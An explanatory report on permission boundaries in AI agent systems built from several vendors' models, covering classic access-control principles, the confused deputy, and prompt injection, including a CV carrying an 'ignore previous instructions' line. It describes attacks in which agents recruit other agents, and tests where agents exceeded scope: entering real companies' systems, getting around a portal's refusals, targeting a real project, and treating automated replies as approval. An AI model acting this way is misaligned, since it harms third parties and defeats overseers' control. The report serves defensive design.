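# Permission boundaries in AI systems built from several vendors' models

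## Roles, permissions and outputs in a system built from several vendors' models

A permission boundary limits what one part of a computer system may read, change or set in motion. Such limits date back to the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s, whose many users could not all have the same authority. They matter again because organisations now build systems from several companies' language models and other software. A firm might use one company's model to read supplier invoices and another company's agent to prepare the payments. Each part needs some authority to do its job, and each acts on text that some other part produced. Whoever assembles the system must decide what each part may do and whose output it may act on. Fifty years of work on computer security helps a good deal with the first decision but less with the second.

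### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It cannot send an email or change a database record. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. The model returns either an answer or structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

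*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same pattern, with several rounds between agent and model for a single task. The model produces a request, and the program around it carries out the request with whatever credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) the program holds, so the model never accesses the database itself.

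Many tools run on a separate machine called a tool server, which another company often controls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover and call these tools. An agent can call another agent in much the same way, by sending a task as text and getting text back. A component is any part of the system that can produce an output or take an action, whether a model, an agent, a tool server or a plain program. In larger systems, one component, the orchestrator, splits a task and assigns the pieces.

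Several organisations are involved in a system like this. A model provider trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The supplier of the agent framework writes the loop. Another organisation may run the tool server, and the action takes effect on a software platform such as a mail service, an accounting package or a bank. The deployer is the organisation that connects these pieces and runs the result. The operator is a person at the deployer who supervises the system or approves what it does. One company can have several of these roles, but the deployer is responsible for dividing up authority because it alone chose the combination.

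### Who is asking and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which people often confuse with it, determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined both terms much as engineers still use them. It used "principal" for the entity that receives permissions and is accountable for their use.

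An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. It grants access, but according to NIST's 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, it does not prove identity, because anybody who gets hold of it can call the service. The service's owner cannot tell afterwards who the caller was. The newer identity standards handle identity and permissions separately. OpenID Connect carries proof of identity, OAuth 2.0 governs the tokens that carry permissions, and SPIFFE gives a running program its own cryptographic identity.

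Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job and then assigns people or programs to that job. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example works this way, although they did not use the term. A reservation agent can make bookings, and can cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights he handles. The airline might withhold the list from reservation staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Roles are easy to administer, but they tend to accumulate permissions, and NIST counts broad role-based entitlements among the problems that organisations have not yet eliminated.

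Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the requester, the resource and the moment. For example, a rule might allow a file to be opened only on weekdays between nine and four. One standard of this type, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, objects and their attributes as a graph and can change the policy in response to events. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents for that reason, and because it has delegation and least privilege built in.

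A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both names a resource and permits its use. If Alice wants to print a document, she passes the printing program a capability for that document, which lets the program read it. The program cannot read her other files because it has no capabilities for them and cannot make any.

Textbooks often draw permissions as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access control list stores a column with the file, while a list of capabilities stores a row with the user. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that the two are not equivalent. With access lists, a program first names a file and the system then looks up whether to allow the request, so the name and the permission are separate. In the capability systems they defend, a program that can name a resource already has the authority to use it. The difference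 matters in practice when one program acts on behalf of somebody else.

### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, three of which apply most directly to systems of agents. Least privilege means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine if a privilege is misused.

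Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. The checks apply during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they require a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since then.

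Separation of duties means that no single component or person can complete a risky action alone. Saltzer and Schroeder described "separation of privilege" using the example of a lock with two keys, like that on a bank safe-deposit box. If different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, one accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the lock.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while complete mediation had not taken hold. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A payroll program uses the same tables every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and Booth and colleagues pose as an open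 question how to establish least privilege when the actions an agent needs are not fully predictable at deployment.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most everyday software grants access based on the account a program runs under. When a program on a Unix machine asks to open a file by name, the operating system checks that account and allows or refuses the request. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for the right person. Many agents run this way today. A developer who installs an agent on her laptop under her own account gives it access to everything she can reach, and NIST warns that the agent can then impersonate her.

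The standard example of what goes wrong comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. It describes an episode some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.) Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

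The company's billing information was also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The customer had no right to write to BILL but did not need to break in, because the compiler had that right and used it on the customer's behalf. A component is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

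The obvious fixes are inadequate. Preventing the compiler from writing debugging output anywhere in SYSX could block someone who has proper access to that directory and wants the output there. Refusing only the name BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list. Hardy's colleagues added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen logical operators.

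Hardy's own answer was capabilities. The compiler gets a capability for STAT, the customer supplies one for the debugging file, and a customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in the approach, but his reasoning does not depend on that. The industry still mostly stayed with ambient authority.

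### Outputs that inform, instruct or trigger

An attacker can often misuse a language model by writing ordinary prose, whereas the Tymshare customer needed to know the name of a particular file.

Engineers have seen the underlying fault before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, which let callers whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how Signaling System 7 fixed this in the 1980s by sending commands on a separate channel. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

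Prompt injection is the language-model version of this problem. Somebody places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that tells a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. David C argues that developers have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query here, because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to prioritise the real instructions. He doubts that these measures will ever remove the risk, and calls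 the model an "inherently confusable deputy". If its output can call tools, he advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

An output can affect the component that receives it in three ways. It can inform the recipient by adding to the material the recipient works from, as in "this candidate has six years of experience". It can instruct the recipient by setting its task or next step, as in "invite this candidate to interview". Or it can trigger an action, when the receiving software executes the output as it stands. For example, a calendar program that receives a well-formed request sends the invitation without any check on whether it should be sent.

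In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance whether a given message can supply data, give an instruction or trigger an action. Whatever a candidate types into the field for years of experience remains a value in that field. Language models make these distinctions less clear. When one model's summary of a CV becomes another model's input, the second model may follow a sentence in the summary that reads like an order. Its reply can contain a tool call, which the surrounding program will run. A false statement can be as effective as a hidden command. If the agent's task is to invite approved candidates, a candidate can get an interview by writing "The hiring manager has already approved this candidate" in the CV.

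Ordinary permissions do not catch this because they govern access to resources, such as whether the agent may read the folder of CVs or write to the calendar. The recruiting agent is rightly allowed to do both, since its job requires them. Every check therefore passes, even though the wrong person gets an interview. The fault is that a stranger's text determined how the agent used its access to the calendar. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that they dealt mainly with direct access to information, and thought this was perhaps the main flaw in how they developed the subject.

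The classic information-flow rules leave the same gap, because they deal with secrets. Under the two rules Miller and colleagues describe, users may read only material at or below their own clearance and write only to files at or above it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. But the least trusted user may still write to a file that the most trusted user reads, and in a system of agents this upward flow is the dangerous one. The designer also needs a record of where each piece of text came from, such as a label that stays with it, and a rule for what the system may do in response to that text.

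### What several vendors add

Components from several suppliers may not share an identity system, which adds to the problems that a single-supplier system can also have. One tool server might accept tokens that identify the agent and limit it to certain operations, while an older platform accepts only an API key, which gives broad access and doesn't identify who is using it. When work passes from one to the other, the identity of the person who started it can be lost.

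Standards bodies are working on this, and they are at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) came from a subgroup set up to model threats in AI identity management. Booth and colleagues confine their initial project to uses inside an enterprise, where it is easier to control and observe the agents, and leave external agents from untrusted sources out of it. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still gives its status as soliciting comments. (The centre now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the draft had "AI".)

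Vendors' default permissions also differ. One vendor's framework might ask for confirmation before each tool call, while another's might run any tool on its list. If a deployer connects them without changing the settings, the looser rule applies wherever work passes to the looser component. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system tends to show up quickly because someone complains about being refused. In a system that permits everything no rule forbids, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

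No party is guaranteed to see the whole chain. The model provider receives the model's input and output text, but may never learn what a tool then did. The tool server's owner sees a request and a token, but usually not the CV or email that prompted the request. The platform records an action by an account. The deployer is best placed to combine this information, but it depends on its own logs and whatever the vendors choose to supply. A problem can therefore go unnoticed even if each party checks its own part of the chain.

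Hardy noticed a similar problem in his compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff added the licence for SYSX. To discover this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote to a file. Tymshare at least controlled both the compiler and the licence. A deployer who adds a new tool to a vendor's agent often cannot read the agent's code, and the vendor may not know that the tool exists.

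## How a component comes to act outside its scope

A component's scope is the set of actions the deployer wants it to take for its current job, and its permissions are the actions the system allows. The two often differ because the scope may exist only in a task description or an administrator's head, while the permissions are software settings. A component can therefore act outside its scope even when every permission check allows the action.

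This can happen in four ways. Somebody may grant a component more than its job needs. A weak component may get a stronger one to act for it. Two components may have permissions that are harmless separately but harmful together. A component may also overstep while pursuing its task, with no attacker involved. (A thief with a vendor's stolen credentials can do similar damage, but then the component itself need not misbehave at all.)

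For example, a company that pays suppliers' invoices could run into all four. Suppose it uses three components, each from a different vendor: a reader that extracts the amount and bank account from each invoice, a records agent that keeps the supplier list up to date, and a payment agent that prepares the transfers.

### A grant broader than the job

The invoice reader needs to open new messages in one mailbox. A busy administrator might give it the finance manager's login because that works immediately. The invoice reader can then open the manager's other mail and, if the accounting package accepts the same login, approve payments. The company may not notice for months, since the extra authority makes no difference until the model makes a mistake or someone plants instructions in an invoice. Tymshare's staff similarly let the compiler write to any file in SYSX, although it needed to write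 only to STAT.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar mistake in one of its tests. It had built Zero Energy, a simulation of a small company's network, to find out whether a model could take over a network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's account, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, although the models still had no login credentials. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its uninterrupted runs, and its GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11.

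AISI made the mistake when it set up the network. The internet was off during these runs, so the extra access stayed inside the simulation. But the results apply to an intruder who starts inside the network, and AISI plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version. The models' behaviour didn't reveal the problem because they were attacking the network AISI had told them to attack. To find extra access like this, a reviewer has to compare each component's settings with its job before the work starts.

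### A weak component that recruits a stronger one

If an agent can pass work to other agents, its own permissions are a poor measure of the damage it can do. A component's reach is everything it can cause, directly or by influencing other components. The reach of an agent that looks safe because it only reads and sorts help-desk tickets may therefore include an administrator's powers.

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use for help desks and other internal work, and its Now Assist product adds agents to it. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that these agents could recruit one another even if nobody had placed them in a joint workflow. Three defaults made this possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery. The platform put agents in the same team if an administrator deployed them to the same channel, such as the standard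 chat window. It also marked each agent as discoverable when it was published. When an agent could not finish a task alone, an orchestrator in the background searched the team for one that could.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested what these defaults allowed. He deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records across a large family of tables. He also created a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's, and used it to plant instructions in a ticket. When the administrator ran the categorising agent on that ticket, the agent recruited the record-management agent. The second agent then read a ticket the user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt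 injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email information out of the system.

The access controls on the tickets worked as intended. They would have blocked the user, but they allowed the agents because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. No control checked who had written the text the agents were following. Costello's user needed two confused deputies, rather than the one Tymshare's customer needed, because the agent that read the ticket could not edit records itself.

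ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello described the finding similarly, telling The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI" and that it followed from certain default settings.

ServiceNow's position has some merit, because delegation is the purpose of the feature, customers can change the settings, and AppOmni found that the attack works only when the agents' tools run without supervision. But when an administrator publishes two agents to one chat window, the default settings let one direct the other without the administrator choosing to allow it, and few administrators know about this default. ServiceNow was responsible for the default grouping, and a deployer would be responsible for letting a tool that edits records run unsupervised. AppOmni has a reason to stress the danger, since it sells software that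 monitors Now Assist agents. It reported a demonstration, not an attack on a customer, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, and having a person review each action by a powerful tool. A planted instruction can still mislead an agent in a separate team, but its effects are limited to what that team's agents can do.

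Every agent in Costello's test was ServiceNow's own. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies, partly to see whether they would act on a harmful request from another agent. The paper's published versions give different figures. The one that covers 18 models includes four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, three from Google, three from Mistral and six that the researchers ran through Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. Each model controlled an agent that could run commands on a test computer. An attack succeeded if the agent installed and ran malware there.

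The researchers delivered the harmful request in three ways. In direct injection, the agent's prompt contained the request. In poisoned retrieval, a user asked an ordinary question, and the agent found the request in a document it looked up to answer. In the peer test, one agent read documents and dealt with the user but could not run commands, so it passed the request to a second agent that could.

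Direct injection compromised 17 of the 18 models, poisoned retrieval compromised 15, and the peer request compromised all 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the request when it came in a retrieved document but carried it out when it came from another agent. In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. With poisoned retrieval and peer requests, users still got correct answers to their questions, so they had no reason to suspect an attack.

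These percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. The researchers tried six versions of the request on each model, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. An attacker with only one try would succeed somewhat less often. The most effective version had a success rate of 77.8% with poisoned documents and 100% between agents.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment does not fully isolate trust. The agent that ran commands had only one job, to execute whatever the other agent sent, and the command reached it without the urgent language that had surrounded it in the document. The model may have complied because of its job description, or because it had less to be suspicious of. Deployers have the same problem whichever explanation is right, since many real systems give an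 agent this job and pass it requests without urgent language. All the models tested date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to models sold now.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool meant for a single network check in place of the general command tool. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked. The peer request failed on all three models because the receiving agent extracted the one network address it needed and ignored the rest. It worked again on all three when the researchers substituted a broader tool that could start other programs. The narrow tool therefore gave some protection against the peer request, even though the agent still accepted requests from its peer. It gave none against the other two attacks, so a deployer can't assume that a tool described as having a narrow use is limited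 to that use.

### Permissions that are harmful only together

In the illustrative invoice system, the records agent may update a supplier's bank details, and the payment agent may pay approved invoices to the account on file. Both permissions are reasonable. But if a forged letter leads the records agent to change those details on Monday, the payment agent will send Tuesday's payment to the forger. The payment agent has received no unusual request, and the two agents may never have exchanged a message. They are connected only through the supplier list, which the payment agent reads after the records agent has updated it.

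This makes the problem harder to notice than recruitment, where a log would at least contain a request from one agent to another. A vendor testing its own product would not find it either, because the harmful combination may exist only in the deployer's system. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that coding agents from different vendors on one machine could alter one another's settings.

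Credentials can connect components in the same way. CyberScoop reports that in outside testing of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing access tokens that another agent had left behind. The tokens were for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It is normal for an agent to need a token for its job or to be able to read files in its working area, but no boundary stopped one agent from picking up the other's credentials. Whoever ran the test environment was responsible for keeping the agents apart.

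A person who approves the agents' actions may not see the combination either. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an approval screen that shows one agent's general intention but hides the payment and database operations that other agents will perform as a result. They compiled their list of threats with the help of a generative model and did not measure how often this happens, so the risk is more plausible than established. It does follow from the way many products work, since each vendor's screen covers that vendor's agent and nobody has built one for the whole sequence.

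The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of components. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 3 pairs for three components and 45 for ten. A reviewer can skip most of these pairs because their components share no data, credentials or tools. The remaining pairs need a joint review of what somebody could do with both sets of permissions at once.

### Overstepping with no attacker

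When OpenAI set out the safeguards GPT-6 Astra would need, it treated malicious use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate dangers. Most security engineering deals with malicious use. During 2026, however, several agents broke into systems although nobody had tried to mislead them. They kept pursuing their task past the point where the people in charge expected them to stop.

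#### The tests run by Irregular

AI developers hire the company Irregular to test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed that their models entered other organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular that left the models connected to the internet.

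In Google's case, from May 2026, Gemini's task was to obtain information from a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and Gemini entered its service. In two other runs, it found publicly available login details for other companies and used them to enter their systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that the model stopped in all three instances. Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

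Meta described its own case in a similar tone. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Meta's statement that its model had not escaped from a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack. This partly defends the model but is less reassuring about the test, because the model had nothing to escape from if the environment was open to the internet.

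The environment lacked network isolation, which was Irregular's responsibility because it ran the environment. No software outside the model restricted its connections to the machines that represented the fictional company. A list of permitted addresses would have prevented the confusion with the real company and blocked the other two intrusions. A second weakness was that the task identified the target by name. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side.

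The developers were also partly responsible, since they supplied powerful models to an environment that another company had configured. OpenAI said afterwards that it would review its procedures for outside testing. One contractor's error had affected the models of four developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four in late July and that they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last.

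#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused it some of the information. The agent found a way around the refusals and opened both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

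Two boundaries failed here. The Australian government was responsible for the portal, an old system whose access controls failed. The minister for government services has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. OpenAI was responsible for the agent, and any limits it had placed on the agent did not make it stop when a website refused access. The program running an agent passes a refusal back to the model like any other result, and the model may then try something else. Software outside the model therefore has to end the attempt if a refusal is meant to be final.

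Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the breach promptly. OpenAI found it during a review that began after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. It notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

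#### Instructions as the only boundary

A deployer might hope to prevent such incidents by telling the agent more clearly what is off limits. AISI has collected the best evidence on this, some of it by accident. Willison quotes its technical paper on an incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 122 attempts at two of AISI's cyber challenges, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times, and some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to get harmful code into a real open-source project. AISI ran the environment and was responsible for what the agents could reach from it. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

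AISI later investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real target for a simulated one. It edited a summary of the model's actions up to that point to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

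In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. But the replays all started from one point in one incident, with the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models disabled, so 83% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

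AISI also tested how often OpenAI's models carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the test's scope, using a simulation that could not affect live systems. A supply-chain attack corrupts a piece of software in order to reach the people who use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity, were off.

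AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems and rule out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

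Asking for approval also failed as a safeguard. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A request for approval protects nobody unless the action has to wait for an answer from a person who can refuse. A deployer who reads only the log might miss this and count Astra's question as a sign of caution.

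AISI, which ran the simulation, deliberately left the out-of-scope targets within the model's reach and tested without the classifiers to study the model's own conduct. In a deployed system, OpenAI would be responsible for the classifiers, and the deployer would be responsible for restricting what the agent could connect to.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models' safety in the opposite order. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different tasks and conditions. AISI also warns that a model may behave differently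 if it detects a simulation. A deployer therefore cannot take 0% or 29.2% as the rate for its own system.

Sources disagree on how often models act outside their scope and which models do so. AISI had already found in July that every model it tested sometimes took out-of-scope or prohibited actions to complete its cyber tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standard for staying within scope and authorisation. A better model may need fewer interventions, but the deployer still needs an enforcement point, software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the model requests.

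### Controls for each kind of failure

A control that works against one of these failures may do nothing about another. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because nobody had planted any. Narrow permissions for the records agent and the payment agent would not protect the invoice company from a forged change of bank details, since each agent needs the permission it uses. Network limits would not have stopped the Now Assist agents from copying a ticket, because the copying took place within a single platform.

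AISI cautions that sandboxes (closed environments that confine a program) and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The controls below address each cause, but none is guaranteed to be sufficient alone.

| How the component oversteps | Documented case | Control that could stop it | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its permissions are broader than its job | Models started AISI's Zero Energy test with too much access | Permissions limited to the present task, with a check of the settings before work starts | The deployer, or whoever configures the environment |
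| A weaker component recruits it | Now Assist agents could find and call one another by default | Limits on which components may call it and whose text it may act on; single-purpose tools; supervision of powerful tools | The platform vendor for the defaults, the deployer for the final settings |
| Its permissions combine with another component's | GPT-5.6 Sol reused tokens that another agent had left | Separate working areas and credentials; joint review of connected components; separation of duties for risky actions | The deployer |
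| It oversteps with no attacker involved | Irregular's tests, the Medicare portal and AISI's simulations | Network isolation; an enforcement point outside the model; approval that the action must wait for | Whoever runs the agent's environment, with the target's owner responsible for its own access controls |

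## Listing the components, their credentials and who can change them

Setting permission boundaries starts with an inventory of components, because a deployer cannot narrow the permissions of a component it has forgotten about, or keep two components apart without knowing that they share a password. For every component, the inventory records the vendor, the identity it runs under, the credentials it holds, what it can read and change, and which other components it can call. It also records who can change the component's model, prompt, tools or default settings, and which person at the deployer is responsible for it.

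A large company's inventory may be long. The analyst firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals at North American organisations for *AI Agents and Identity Security* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*, the number of separate agent projects they were involved in was 22, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. A project can contain many agents, so a full inventory could have far more than 22 rows.

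Many companies have no such list. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 47% of chief information security officers were confident they could identify all the AI agents in their environment. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from concern about untracked agents, but a survey of 228 professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also gives cause for concern. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that most of the surveyed organisations had agents in their core systems, while responsibility for the agents' access was fragmented.

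Starting from the credentials is more reliable than starting from a diagram of the intended design, which leaves out whatever people connected later. The mail service, the accounting package and the bank can usually list the accounts, keys and connected applications that have access. Somebody then traces every entry to a component and an owner, and removes any that nobody can explain.

The search has to include tools that employees connected on their own. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a 2026 breach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that began when an employee adopted an outside AI tool. Password-stealing software later compromised the tool's vendor, and attackers used a token with overly broad permissions to get into Vercel's internal systems.

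### The invoice-payment system

A fuller version of the invoice-payment system shows what an inventory contains. The firm, its vendors and all its figures are illustrative. Five of its components use language models, and a human Approver decides whether each payment should go ahead. The components' work involves eight actions:

- in the mailbox, reading mail and sending mail;
- in the accounting platform, reading a supplier's record, editing its bank details, reading a purchase order (the firm's record of what it ordered) and drafting a payment;
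- at the bank, releasing a payment;
- in the firm's own records, writing to the audit log.

Part of the inventory might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Job | Components it can call | Who can change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Vendor A | Extracts the amount and bank account from each invoice | None | Vendor A (model, prompt, defaults) | Accounts payable manager |
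| Planner | Vendor B | Splits the work on each invoice and assigns the parts | All four others | Vendor B (model, defaults); the firm's systems team (prompt, tools) | Head of finance systems |
| Records agent | Vendor C, inside its accounting platform | Keeps the supplier list up to date | Other agents on the platform, if the settings allow it | Vendor C (model, prompt, defaults); the platform administrator (settings) | Platform administrator |
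| Payment agent | The firm's own code, on vendor B's model | Prepares the transfers | None | Vendor B (model); the firm's developers (everything else) | Lead developer |
| Checker | Vendor D | Compares each draft payment with the invoice and the purchase order | None | Vendor D (model, defaults); the financial controller (list of checks) | Financial controller |

Vendor B appears in two rows, so if it changes its model, the Planner and the Payment agent may both behave differently, even though the firm wrote the Payment agent itself. The other vendors may depend on vendor B too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of the 30 widely used agents it studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The firm should ask each vendor which model its component uses, because a Checker that runs on the Planner's model may repeat the Planner's mistakes.

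The column on changes should name people as well as vendors. Anyone who can edit the Payment agent's prompt or give it new tools can influence how it uses its permissions, so edit access needs as much protection as the permissions do. This also applies when the editor is another agent, as with the coding agents that could alter one another's settings.

The Approver's login also belongs in the inventory. A component that can use it could approve its own payments.

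### One credential for all five components

Suppose the firm got the system running quickly by creating one account with access to the mailbox, the accounting platform, the bank and the log, and giving its key to all five components. Each component can take all eight actions, so the system allows all 40 component-action pairs. The Checker can release the payment it is supposed to check, and the Reader can edit a supplier's bank details.

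When the components had separate permissions, a forger needed both the Records agent and the Payment agent to redirect a payment. With the shared key, any one of the five components can change the account and pay into it, so an instruction planted in an invoice needs to mislead only the Reader. Even if the firm's diagram still shows five separate jobs, the mail service, the accounting platform and the bank treat all five components as a single user with every permission. How far the firm can reduce the 40 depends on how it divides the work into roles.

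The shared key also makes an incident hard to investigate. If a supplier's account number changes, the accounting platform records that the shared account changed it, so any of the five components could be responsible. All five can also write to the audit log, so its entries are weak evidence. To cut off vendor A, the firm has to replace the key for every component, which may stop all payments until it finishes. Microsoft warns in its guidance that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete.

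This set-up is common enough to matter. In Okta's survey, 21% of organisations controlled agents' access with shared credentials or broad service accounts.

Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. It also recommends deciding whether each agent acts under its own identity, under a user's delegated permissions or under a mix of the two. Agents in the same system can differ in this. The Payment agent might always use its own account, while the Records agent might take on the privileges of whoever started the task, as ServiceNow's agents did by default. The inventory row for the Records agent would then have to list everyone who can start it, because its permissions vary with the user.

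### Credentials in a vendor's hands

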